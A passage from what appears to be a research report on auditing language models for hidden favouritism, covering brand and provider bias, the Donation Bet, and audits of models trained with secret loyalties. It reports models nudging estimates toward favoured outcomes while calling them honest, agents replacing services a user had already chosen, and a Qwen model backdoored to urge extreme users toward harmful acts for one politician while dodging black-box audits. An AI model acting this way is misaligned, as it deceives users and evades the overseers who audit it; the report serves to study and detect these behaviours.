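In the same study, brand explained only 1.2% of the variation in rankings, compared with 82% for product quality, but those shares depend on how widely the experimenters vary quality. Among medium-quality products, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 out of ten and invented brands 5.6. An audit restricted to products of similar quality would have attributed much more of the variation to brand.

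The models might also have been avoiding unknown names instead of favouring known ones. Chu and Hou argue that the low break-even point rules this out, but it rules out only strong distrust of unfamiliar names, and mild distrust would produce the same result. They acknowledge that their design does not separate name recognition from what the model has learned about the brand.

### Changing the source and keeping the content

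An auditor can also attach different names to the same text. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models this way on choices between news stories, research papers and online sellers. The content in each pair was equivalent, so a model that judged only the content should have had no consistent favourite.

Most of the larger models strongly favoured certain sources, and some of their choices were reasonable. Models picked papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was medicine, but 19% when it was computer vision. They picked Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. These preferences follow expertise, which suggests the models treat a source as evidence of quality.

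Other choices are harder to defend. Models responded differently to a source's age and its founding year, although both convey the same information. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt gave its name, but in 53% when it gave its handle on X. Reputation cannot explain this difference, because the name and the handle identify the same organisation.

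Khan and colleagues also used real news about 3,855 events, with one article for each event from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When they swapped the outlets' names without changing the articles, the choices of most larger models shifted with the names. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference.

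The swap proves that the outlet's name affected the choice, but not that the models gave it too much weight. A reader often cannot check a news report from its text alone, so the outlet's record for accuracy is relevant. Judging whether the weight is right would require independent data on that record.

The standard is clearer for shopping, because the user states what the product must have. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 agents 4,822 requests for products, hotels or academic papers and let them search the web. They compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and moved each result through every position in the list. Every agent preferred some websites and avoided others in all three fields. For example, all 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target.

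These preferences could outweigh what the user had asked for. Song and colleagues looked at pairs where one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected only one. The table gives the median share of cases in which the agent selected the worse item.

| Website of the worse item | Website of the better item | Worse item selected |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
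| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

But the items may have differed in other ways, and the researchers identified the preferred websites from the same runs. A website whose listings had some unmeasured advantage would both look preferred and win more of these comparisons.

Song and colleagues therefore kept the titles and descriptions fixed and swapped the website names. In every field, every agent selected items more often when they carried the name of a preferred website. The difference ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 2 to 24 for hotels, where three of the 12 results were not statistically significant. Each trial offered only two items, so a difference of 65 points means the agent chose the item with the preferred name about 82% of the time.

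Some of this preference came from missing information. When a user asked for a certain price and the listings gave none, agents sometimes reasoned that the preferred shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings made all five agents tested choose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. But Qwen3.5-27B still chose it about 94% of the time, so the missing price explains little of that agent's behaviour.

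A model can also learn a preference through sound inference and keep it when the evidence no longer supports it. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products from shops with invented names. One shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs. When both products met the request equally well, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, compared with about 50% before training.

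A service's reputation is a weaker justification for favouring it when the user has already chosen another. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that models writing code favour the services of certain providers, such as Google, and sometimes replace a service already in the user's code with one from a preferred provider. Replacing the user's choice is a fault whoever owns the new service, but it does not necessarily show bias towards the model's own maker. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of how agents select tools did not examine whether the favoured tools came from the model's own provider.

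### Separating loyalty from reputation

Each model has only one maker, which limits what a test of a single model can show. Suppose that estimates vary between companies with a standard deviation of 2 points, for reasons unrelated to who made the model. The gap between one company and the average of five rivals would then have a standard deviation of

2 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 2.2 points

A gap of 3 points would not be unusual. As with names on résumés, collecting more answers cannot reduce this uncertainty. Adding rivals helps only a little because there is still only one maker.

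The auditor can get around this by testing models from two companies on the same pair of names. Let r be the advantage that company A's reputation gives it over company B. Let a be the extra favour that A's model shows to A, and b the extra favour that B's model shows to B. The gaps in favour of A are

A's model: r + a

B's model: r − b

Subtracting the second from the first cancels reputation and leaves a + b, the two models' combined favouritism. In the proofs task of Agentic Grading, the gap in favour of Claude Opus 3 over GPT-4o was 11 points for Claude Code and zero for Codex, so a + b is 11 points. The calculation does not separate a from b. Codex may have been impartial, or a preference for OpenAI may have cancelled out Anthropic's better reputation.

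The subtraction works only if both models hold the same view of the companies' merits. To check this, the researchers asked the models behind the two agents how well each labelled model would perform. For chat questions, each rated the rival company's larger model above its own company's, yet the agents chose the opposite way, so honest beliefs about ability do not explain those choices well. For proofs, Claude's ratings agreed with its choices, so beliefs might account for the 11 points. A third agent, built on Alibaba's Qwen, favoured the Anthropic labels even though none of the four labels named Alibaba, so part of Claude Code's preference may be one an outsider would share.

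Outsiders also provide a better baseline than chance. In *DecisionBench* (2026), agents could pass parts of a task to other models. Anthropic's agents chose Anthropic models about as often as chance would predict, while agents from every other company chose them more often than that. Compared with those agents, Anthropic's may have under-used their own company's models. GPT-5.5 chose OpenAI models 3.65 times as often as chance, although that figure rests on only 52 choices. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of models that grade other models' answers, includes an outside baseline in its measure. It calculates how much more a grader favours a related model than human raters do, then subtracts the same figure for six control graders.

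A neutral baseline shows where a gap comes from. In Job Offer, when Anthropic was the current employer, Claude Fable 5's answers were close to those for pairs of other companies. When Anthropic made the offer, its answers were clearly more favourable to leaving. The bias therefore came mainly from promoting Anthropic's offer rather than discouraging people from leaving Anthropic. A baseline that names no company is less informative, since mentioning any investment might change the answer. Using an invented company would keep the wording the same, but the model may respond less favourably to an unknown name.

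Another control keeps the companies fixed and changes which one the model takes to be its maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to match the names of AI systems with positive and negative words. The table shows how often GPT-4o's answers favoured "GPT" over "Gemini".

| How GPT-4o received the task | Answers favouring GPT |
|---|---|
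| Public website | 98% |
| API, with no statement of identity | 53% (not significantly different from 50%) |
| API, told that it was ChatGPT | 94% |
| API, told that it was Gemini | 0.2% |

Reputation cannot explain the last two rows, because the two names and the model's information about them stayed the same. The preference even appeared when the assigned identity was an invented model called Kingo. Telling a model that it was *not* ChatGPT did not produce the same preference for GPT, so exposure to the name alone is unlikely to be the cause.

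Matching words is very different from giving advice, though Lehr and colleagues report similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and technology proposals. An identity swap would also miss favouritism towards a particular company if it came from training and did not depend on what the model was told about itself.

Hiding the names prevents favouritism better than asking a model to ignore them. In Agentic Grading, a general instruction to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the label effect in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. Hiding names is practical for grading, but not when the user needs to know which company to deal with.

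### What it means to find no gap

When a beneficiary swap finds no difference, the model may be impartial, or it may have no preference between the beneficiaries tested. *Value Leakage* raises this problem about its own results, where GPT-5.5 may have set aside a preference for OpenAI or never had one.

Another experiment in the study suggests that GPT-5.5 is not impartial in general. Models rated 100 leisure activities and then, in separate sessions, were asked to choose randomly between two of them for a group of friends. GPT-5.5's ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. Since its preferences influenced choices that were meant to be random, any strong preference for OpenAI would probably have shown too, unless its training had specifically discouraged favouring the company. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the reverse pattern at its highest reasoning setting, with no such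 bias in its random picks but favouritism towards Anthropic in AI Bubble.

To interpret a null result, an auditor needs at least one pair of beneficiaries where the model is known to prefer one over the other. The auditor can look for a preference in one set of tasks and test whether it affects answers in another. This is more reliable than asking the model, since Khan and colleagues found that stated preferences often matched actual choices poorly. The auditor should also check that the model has the information it needs to show favouritism. GPT-4o's preference for itself disappeared through the API because nothing in the prompt identified it as GPT-4o.

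Finding no favouritism on one task is only weak evidence that a model will show none on others. GPT-5.4 showed no favouritism towards OpenAI in the AI Bubble or AGI Tweet tasks, but when it was the model behind Codex, it preferred chat answers labelled GPT-4o to those labelled Claude Opus 3.

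## Testing whether favouritism pursues an aim

Suppose a coding agent recommends its maker's cloud service more often than a rival's. The model may have learned to associate the company's name with quality. It may be imitating something in its context, such as a log in which other agents chose the same service. Or it may be recommending the service with the aim of helping the company.

These explanations call for different remedies. Hiding the name should remove the effect of an association, and clearing the log should stop imitation. A model that aims to help the company may find another way to do so if the obvious one is blocked.

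### What an aim predicts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if its customers became more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The firm adapts only if it knows that its customers have changed. An auditor therefore has to change what an answer leads to, tell the model about the change, and check in a separate session that the model understood. The definition also implies that a system acting for the sake of an outcome should stop adapting once its action can no longer affect that outcome, and the auditor can check this too.

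A beneficiary swap cannot show whether this criterion is met. Replacing one company with another changes both the name and the party that gains, so an association with the name and an aim to benefit the company would produce the same gap. A consequence swap keeps both parties in the prompt and reverses which answer helps which party. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

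| Change to the test | Association | Imitation | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse which answer helps the beneficiary | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answer reverses |
| Reverse the behaviour shown in the context | Answer stays the same | Answer reverses | Answer stays the same |
| Remove the answer's effect on the beneficiary | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap disappears |

Real models may combine all three, and a consequence swap can separate part of the mixture. Suppose that a model's estimate of some quantity normally exceeds a threshold half the time. Let s be the shift caused by anything that stays the same in both versions, such as the names, and g the shift towards whichever side helps the favoured party. The share of estimates above the threshold is then

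High answers help: 50% + s + g

Low answers help: 50% + s − g

Only g is evidence of an aim. If the two shares are 75% and 35%, half their difference is 20 points, so g = 20 points. Their average of 55% is 5 points above 50%, so s = 5 points.

The method works best when the answer is not about the beneficiary. The Job Offer test reversed which answer helped Anthropic by making it the current employer in one version and the prospective employer in the other. But a model that thought well of Anthropic would favour the Anthropic job in both versions, even with no aim of helping the company. Asking for an estimate of an unrelated quantity avoids this problem, because a good opinion of the company gives no reason to raise the estimate in one version and lower it in the other.

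Kenton and colleagues also point out that a system can lack an aim that its makers had. If a heater started cooling the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, though its designers would have built it differently had they known it would happen. Similarly, training might reward a model for answers that help its maker and leave the model with a fixed habit of giving them. A consequence swap would find no aim in that model, but the habit would still harm users.

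### The Donation Bet

The Donation Bet experiment in *Value Leakage* is a consequence swap. The user asks for the most accurate estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions a bet with a friend. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, they will donate to "some good cause"; if not, to "some bad cause". A second version swaps the causes and keeps the threshold.

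The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so if the model ignored the bet, its estimates would fall on the good side about half the time. Naming a number can pull estimates towards it, but this effect cancels out because both versions name the same number.

Each model answered nine such questions 100 times in each version. The bias score is 0 if half the estimates send the money to the good cause and 1 if all of them do. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, meaning roughly 90% of their estimates sent the money to the good cause. GPT-5.6 scored lowest among the leading models, at 0.16, or 58% of its estimates.

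The models' reasoning shows how some of them reached their estimates. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million giraffe spots, then revised its assumptions about spots per giraffe and lowered the total to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. It repeatedly described its figures as honest while doing so.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same pattern across the nine questions. Its typical first estimate was 8% above the threshold when high answers helped the good cause, and at the threshold when low answers did. Its typical last estimates were 12% above and 12% below. Qwen3.6's estimates moved similarly in both versions, so its gap did not widen in this way.

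Ordinary second thoughts would not produce this pattern, because a model unaffected by the bet would be equally likely to abandon a first estimate on either side. Claude Opus 4.8 ended on the opposite side 8% of the time after starting on the good side and 48% of the time after starting on the bad side. Most models also reasoned for longer after a first estimate on the bad side, which suggests that a favourable result led them to stop sooner.

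A model's written statements about its intentions are weaker evidence. Qwen3.6 sometimes wrote that it should aim for the good side, while the Claude models usually claimed to be ignoring the bet. *Counterfactual resampling to analyse model behaviour* examined a Qwen model's reasoning on the giraffe question. Among the runs that stated which side the model meant to land on, 81% did so only after the answer was settled. Such a statement may therefore describe a choice without having caused it.

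### Which consequence matters

The Donation Bet shows that the estimates depend on the stated consequences, but it does not show which aim explains this. *Value Leakage* also tested other wordings on four models, with 180 answers per model for each wording. The Claude models and Gemini were still biased when the bad cause was removed, but only Gemini was biased when the alternative to the good cause was another round of beers.

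If the Claude models were biased only to get the money to the good cause, the beers should have made little difference. The models may have treated the beers as a benefit to the user, or been biased mostly to avoid harm. The bias was at or near its highest in all four models when the only consequence was that the user and the friend might have to run 200 metres naked.

Another set of wordings named two real charities, which is closer to a test of favouritism. The Claude models shifted their estimates to favour Doctors Without Borders over Greenpeace, and UNICEF over the International Red Cross. The other two models showed no bias on any of the five pairs. A charity's reputation has no bearing on how many spots a giraffe has, so a good opinion of the charity is not enough to explain the shift.

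A subtler association might explain the favouritism. In one version, the word "exceeds" appears next to "good cause", and the model could favour the option described in pleasant words without taking into account what happens to the money. An auditor can test this by stating the rule indirectly. For example, the prompt could say that a high estimate lets Ann choose the charity and a low one lets Ben choose, and mention elsewhere which charity each prefers. The model then has to combine two facts to identify which answer helps the favoured charity.

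### Persistence on behalf of a recipient

An agent can also help a beneficiary by trying harder. In Agentic Effort, an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, the user asked a model to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the model tried before giving up. They ran 50 trials for each recipient and excluded refusals.

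All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. The number of attempts correlated with the model's stated preference for a donation to that recipient, at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, with about 17 recipients, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0 to 0.8.

The experiment is a beneficiary swap, so it cannot separate an aim from an association. A model might give up early on a controversial recipient out of caution, as a mild form of refusal. Claude and Gemini also tried hardest when they could choose the recipient, even though they chose recipients that were among those tested separately. The recipient therefore cannot be the only influence on effort. A consequence swap would keep the recipient the same and vary whether completing the payment helped or hurt it, for example by making the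 transfer a donation to the recipient in one version and a withdrawal from its account in the other.

### Imitation in small societies

Favouritism can also come from what an agent has seen others do. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 18 models in about 4,400 small societies. In the basic design, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made one-off decisions, and Chen varied whether it saw the group labels and the record of earlier rounds.

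Favouritism is the points an agent gives to its own group's member minus the points it gives to the other group's member. When agents could not keep any points, a label alone often produced strong favouritism. Allowing them to keep points reduced the label's median effect from about 6 points to about 2 in the 12 models with the largest effects. Adding the record of earlier rounds then raised favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points in most models.

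Some of these changes follow arithmetically from how many points the agents kept. Agents without a record kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points, while agents with a record usually kept fewer than three and so had more to divide unequally. The points also have no value to a model outside the game, so giving them up was only a nominal sacrifice.

Records that Chen wrote by hand provide the stronger evidence. In one, each group had favoured itself. In another, everyone had split the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group had favoured the other group. The table shows the resulting favouritism when agents could keep points and the current labels were hidden.

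| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Favouritism reversed in all 18 models when the behaviour that agents observed in their own group reversed. An agent with a fixed aim of helping its own group would not have started favouring the other group. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do.

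Returning favours could explain part of the result, because when each group favoured itself, the agent's own group had also been generous to the agent. Chen tested this with a record in which the groups still favoured themselves, but one insider had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. Eleven of the 15 OpenAI models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest gave more to the insider. Stronger models therefore seem to judge people they know by their past behaviour. Returning favours explains less about how the models treated strangers, because most models also treated strangers according to their group label after seeing the earlier rounds.

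The size of the effect depends on the prompt's wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of the record in GPT-4.1-mini from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen makes the strong form of the claim for only nine models.

An auditor can test for company favouritism in the same way, by giving an agent one log in which earlier agents chose its maker's product and another in which they chose a rival's. Testing only with an empty log could miss the favouritism. GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the agents played for themselves, but it favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a record of groups that had favoured their own.

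### Further tests of an aim

A model with an aim can be expected to pursue it by whatever means are available. *Value Leakage* tested this by asking GPT-5.5 to choose at random between leisure activities. Giving the model a clock that showed the time to a millionth of a second lowered the correlation between its ratings and its picks only from 0.82 to 0.53. The model often decided which activity a reading stood for after seeing it.

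Claude Opus 4.7 did the same with a choice between climbing Mount Baldy, which it preferred, and an evening at a nightclub. In one run, its rule was that an even number meant the climb. In another, where that rule would have selected the nightclub, it used a different rule. A coin-flipping tool made this harder and reduced GPT-5.5's correlation to 0.14.

To test whether favouritism towards a company pursues an aim, an auditor could make an agent score products with a fixed formula and see whether the bias moves to another step, such as which reviews the agent reads. One simple association would not easily explain favouritism through several unrelated means, though a model could have learned several separate habits.

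Chu and Hou used product ratings to make the favoured option steadily less attractive than its rival. This measures the strength of a preference but not its cause, since a strong association could also lead a model to favour a much worse option. A better test of an aim keeps the disadvantage to the user fixed and varies the benefit to the company, for example by stating that the company earns a commission of $1 or $100. A model that aims to help the company has more reason to favour it at $100. If the amount makes no difference, the result is less informative, because a model may aim to help the company regardless of how much it gains.

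**Actions that cannot help.** *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suggests a direct test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good once that other action was certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

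In the Donation Bet, an auditor could add that the good cause will receive the money whatever the estimate. If the shift disappears, the donation was probably the reason for it; otherwise, the wording itself may be biasing the estimate. The auditor should keep the wording as close to the original as possible and confirm that the model treats the money as guaranteed.

The result can be harder to interpret if a model has several aims. It might favour its maker partly to help the company and partly to please a user who seems to like the company. Guaranteeing the company's benefit removes only the first reason, so the auditor also needs a version that removes only the second and one that removes both.

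### Whose aim the model is serving

A model that shifts its estimate may be trying to help the user instead of the beneficiary. In the Donation Bet, it could reasonably guess that the user would rather support a good cause. Qwen3.6 reasoned this way explicitly in one answer, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 in one answer treated the bet as an attempt to manipulate it. The reluctance to make people run naked is also consistent with a desire to please the user.

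*Value Leakage* tested this with a version in which the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend would choose the charity. The Claude models still shifted their answers to let the user choose, though less than in the original version. Gemini showed a much weaker effect, and GPT-5.5 showed none. Pleasing the user may therefore explain part of the Claude models' bias.

A model that serves the user's presumed wishes is also pursuing an aim, but for the user rather than its maker. An auditor can identify the model's principal, meaning the person or organisation whose interests it serves, by making the user's interests conflict with the maker's. In a company version of the bet, the user could say they hope to buy from the rival, while a high estimate would send the order to the model's maker. A model trying to please the user would lower its estimate, and one trying to help its maker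 would raise it. Every version should keep the request for accuracy, because an honest model would follow neither interest.

### Whether the aim carries over to other tasks

A preference can affect one kind of task but not others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested whether five models' preferences, measured by pairwise comparisons of 72 entities, predicted their behaviour in separate sessions.

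| Task | Relationship with the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two entities to donate to | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred entities in all five models |
| Answering reading questions to win money for an entity | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, the reverse in one, no clear effect in two |
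| Completing complex tasks with tools | No evidence of an effect |

The close match in the first row is unsurprising, since asking which entity a model prefers is much like asking which one deserves a donation. An association alone would be enough to produce this match. The reading questions are a better test of an aim, because a correct answer is connected to the entity only by earning it money. The weak results on these questions suggest that the models did not generally work harder for entities they preferred. However, Slama and colleagues kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which left little room for extra effort.

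An aim can also weaken when a model runs in a different setting. The main Donation Bet results come from models run without the instructions that a company's chat product normally adds. When the researchers added the published instructions for Anthropic's chat website, the bias of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell by more than half.

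## Searching for behaviour that appears only under certain conditions

Some dispositions may appear only when the input contains something specific, such as a certain topic or type of user. This is the disposition's activation condition. A swap tests a hypothesis that someone already has, so an audit will miss the disposition if nobody thinks of its activation condition.

The search becomes much larger when a behaviour needs several conditions at once. An auditor with 100 candidate details can test each one alone with 100 swaps, but there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three to test. Changing one detail at a time in a neutral prompt would miss the behaviour, because no single condition triggers it.

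### A loyalty with two conditions

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician, whom they do not name, under certain conditions. The models encourage users to take extreme and harmful action only when the users already hold extreme views and the action would help that politician. Otherwise, the models act like ordinary assistants.

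The table shows how often the version with 7 billion parameters acted on the loyalty.

| | User's extreme views favour the politician named | User has no such views |
|---|---|---|
| **Favoured politician** | 69.5% of 200 conversations | 1.5% of 200 conversations |
| **Another politician** | 0% of 100 conversations | Not tested |

Suppose an auditor suspects this loyalty and swaps the politician's name for another in ordinary political conversations. If the other name never produces the behaviour, the gap is 1.5 percentage points. The sample-size formula given earlier, with d = 0.015 and V = 0.015 × 0.985 ≈ 0.0148, gives

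n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0148 / 0.015² ≈ 515

conversations per name. When the user holds extreme views, the gap is 69.5 points and ten conversations per name are enough. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples better than the formula, then needs the behaviour in at least five of the ten conversations about the favoured politician and in none of the others. That happens about 95% of the time.

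The figure of 515 may be too low. The 1.5% rate comes from three conversations out of 200, and in half of the 200 the user held extreme views *against* the politician. If all three came from that half, the rate in neutral conversations could be close to zero.

Scoring errors also matter more when the behaviour is rare. A language model judged whether each conversation showed the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its judgements by hand and disagreed with five, all false positives. Two of the five were among 14 conversations that met both conditions and that the model had marked as loyal. At that error rate, the true figure for the 7B model would be closer to 60% than 69.5%, which is still easy to detect. In the neutral setting, wrongly flagging an extra 1% of conversations under both names would raise the required sample from about 515 to about 1,200 per name.

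Loyalties with looser conditions are easier to find. Lamerton and Roger also trained a less selective version of the 7B model. It acted on the loyalty in 5% of conversations without extreme views, in 39% where the user held extreme views against the politician, and in 19% where the user held extreme views in favour of someone else. Politicians who resembled the one the model was loyal to triggered the behaviour most often. One politician triggered it in 9 of 17 conversations, and another in none of 11. An auditor who compared the model's treatment of two similar politicians would therefore have measured a smaller difference.

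Varying many details at once can reveal two details that trigger a behaviour only in combination, without a separate test of every pair. Suppose an auditor writes 2,000 prompts and includes each of 100 details in a random tenth of them. Any two details, A and B, then occur together in about 20 prompts. If the behaviour appears 70% of the time when both are present and never otherwise, the auditor will see about 14 cases in the 200 prompts with A and none in the 1,800 without it. This difference shows that A matters even if the auditor doesn't suspect B. The prompts must still sound natural with about ten details in them, and the method fails if one of the other details suppresses the behaviour.

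### How much the auditor needs to know

Lamerton and Roger also tested how much auditors need to know in advance. They used five techniques, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the start of its answer, and letting it write the user's messages as well as its own. The table gives the share of 150 attempts that revealed the loyalty, based on a manual check.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
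|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician, but not the activation condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

The zeros in the third row do not show that a swap would have failed, because the techniques mostly tried to make the model reveal its loyalty. An auditor who knew the activation condition could instead write conversations with an extreme user and swap in one politician after another. Testing 100 politicians with ten conversations each would take 1,000 conversations.

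Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor in which one language model converses with another to look for bad behaviour. Petri never triggered the loyalty in the settings of the first three rows, even when given the activation condition. When given both the condition and the politician, it elicited loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of 20 conversations with each model. But the untrained 1.5B model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations. A harmful reply that favours a politician alone therefore doesn't show loyalty, because the model might do the same for anyone.

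Swapping the politician helps to separate the two. Lamerton and Roger gave auditors of the 7B model full knowledge of the condition and then named either the favoured politician or one of four others. The five techniques detected loyalty to the favoured politician in nine of 50 attempts (18%), compared with two to four of 50 (4% to 8%) for each of the others. The difference from the highest of the four could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23), so the evidence is that the favoured politician came out ahead of all four. Petri gave a similar result on three of its four scores.

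An auditor who knows neither the politician nor the activation condition could test every plausible combination of the two, though Lamerton and Roger warn that this would be expensive. Testing 50 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 20,000 conversations. A first pass with three conversations per combination would take only 3,000, and would miss a behaviour with a 70% activation rate just 2.7% of the time (0.3³). At the 50% rate that Petri achieved on the 7B model, it would miss the behaviour 12.5% of the time. Neither approach works if the right politician or condition is not on the list.

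### Letting the model suggest the hypothesis

A model's own output can help to fill in that list. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested this on 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours and had learned not to admit it. The investigator, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to the model under test and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, so a successful run could include nine false alarms.

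Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Sheshadri and colleagues put the figure at about 37% in a March 2026 summary. The investigator did well on behaviours that appear in most conversations, such as flattery, and much worse on those that appear only under certain conditions. Success rose to 53.2% when the investigator could also see messages that the tested model had written in the role of the user. A separate model supplied varied prompts to produce these messages.

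One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The basic investigator had no reason to say it worked at Anthropic, so it rarely found this behaviour. But when the tested model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as researchers from different companies and compared the replies. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

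The generated messages suggested the hypothesis, and the last step was an ordinary swap of the user's employer. The messages contained this clue because the model had learned the behaviour from material about users at Anthropic, and it reproduced such users when asked to write the user's side of a conversation. A disposition that developed without such material might leave no similar clue. Even within the benchmark, results depended heavily on how the models were trained. On the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

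Investigators can also have the evidence and still miss the behaviour. One model became more enthusiastic as conversations went on. Summaries from Petri described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Access to Petri's results also drew attention away from other possibilities. Investigators with access identified deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without access, but they identified withholding information that might help someone harm animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) also finds that an automated auditor's results can depend on the context it receives.

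Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, found a related weakness in 11 language models. The models had to discover a hidden rule about sequences of three numbers by proposing sequences and learning whether each one fitted. They often proposed sequences that fitted their current guess, which slowed them down. For example, if the rule is "increasing numbers" and the guess is "even numbers that rise by two", testing 8, 10, 12 cannot expose the mistake. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. An automated auditor could make the same mistake by testing only prompts that contain its suspected activation condition. A swap prevents this by also testing the same prompt without that condition.

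### An automated search for biases

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process, from proposing hypotheses to testing them. They looked for biases that affect a model's decisions but that it does not mention in its reasoning. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose concepts.** The software sorts a set of applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and lists attributes that might influence a decision.
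2. **Edit the inputs.** Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without it or with its opposite. A third model checks whether the edits change anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed concepts.
3. **Test the decisions.** The tested model accepts or rejects both versions, and McNemar's test compares the flips in each direction. Testing starts with about 200 applications and doubles at each stage. It stops early if the evidence is already strong or a significant result has become very unlikely.
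4. **Correct for multiple tests.** The procedure applies the Bonferroni correction, with a further adjustment for checking the results at several stages.
5. **Check the stated reasoning.** A model reads the explanations for decisions that flipped. If more than 30% cite the attribute as a reason, the procedure drops the concept, because the bias is not hidden. A similar check before testing removes concepts that the model routinely cites.

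Arcuschin and colleagues applied this procedure to seven models making decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found that several models favoured women and applicants from minority groups, although no one had specified race or gender as attributes to test. It also found biases that earlier manual audits had not covered. QwQ-32B was more likely to accept job applicants who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and Google's Gemma 3 models were more likely to approve loans when the application was in formal or fluent English. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

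One of the two largest biases was Claude Sonnet 4's preference for ethnic minority applicants in loan decisions. In one case, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspicious for a janitor, but approved the loan when it described him as African American, calling the same income strong. The model cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of its explanations for decisions that changed with the applicant's ethnicity.

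About a third of the reported effects have confidence intervals that include zero, even though they were significant under McNemar's test. The intervals appear not to account for the pairing of the applications, which makes them too wide. The number of findings also doesn't reliably show how many separate biases exist, because six of the hiring concepts tested gender in different ways.

The procedure cannot find a bias that the first model does not propose. Because that model is given only 30 applications, it is unlikely to propose a bias unrelated to their contents. The instructions to the tested model stay fixed, so the search also misses biases that depend on anything outside the application, such as the employer's name. Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on one model. They found gender bias every time, but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. If each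 run has a 40% chance of finding a given bias, there is a 36% chance that two runs will both miss it and about an 8% chance that five will.

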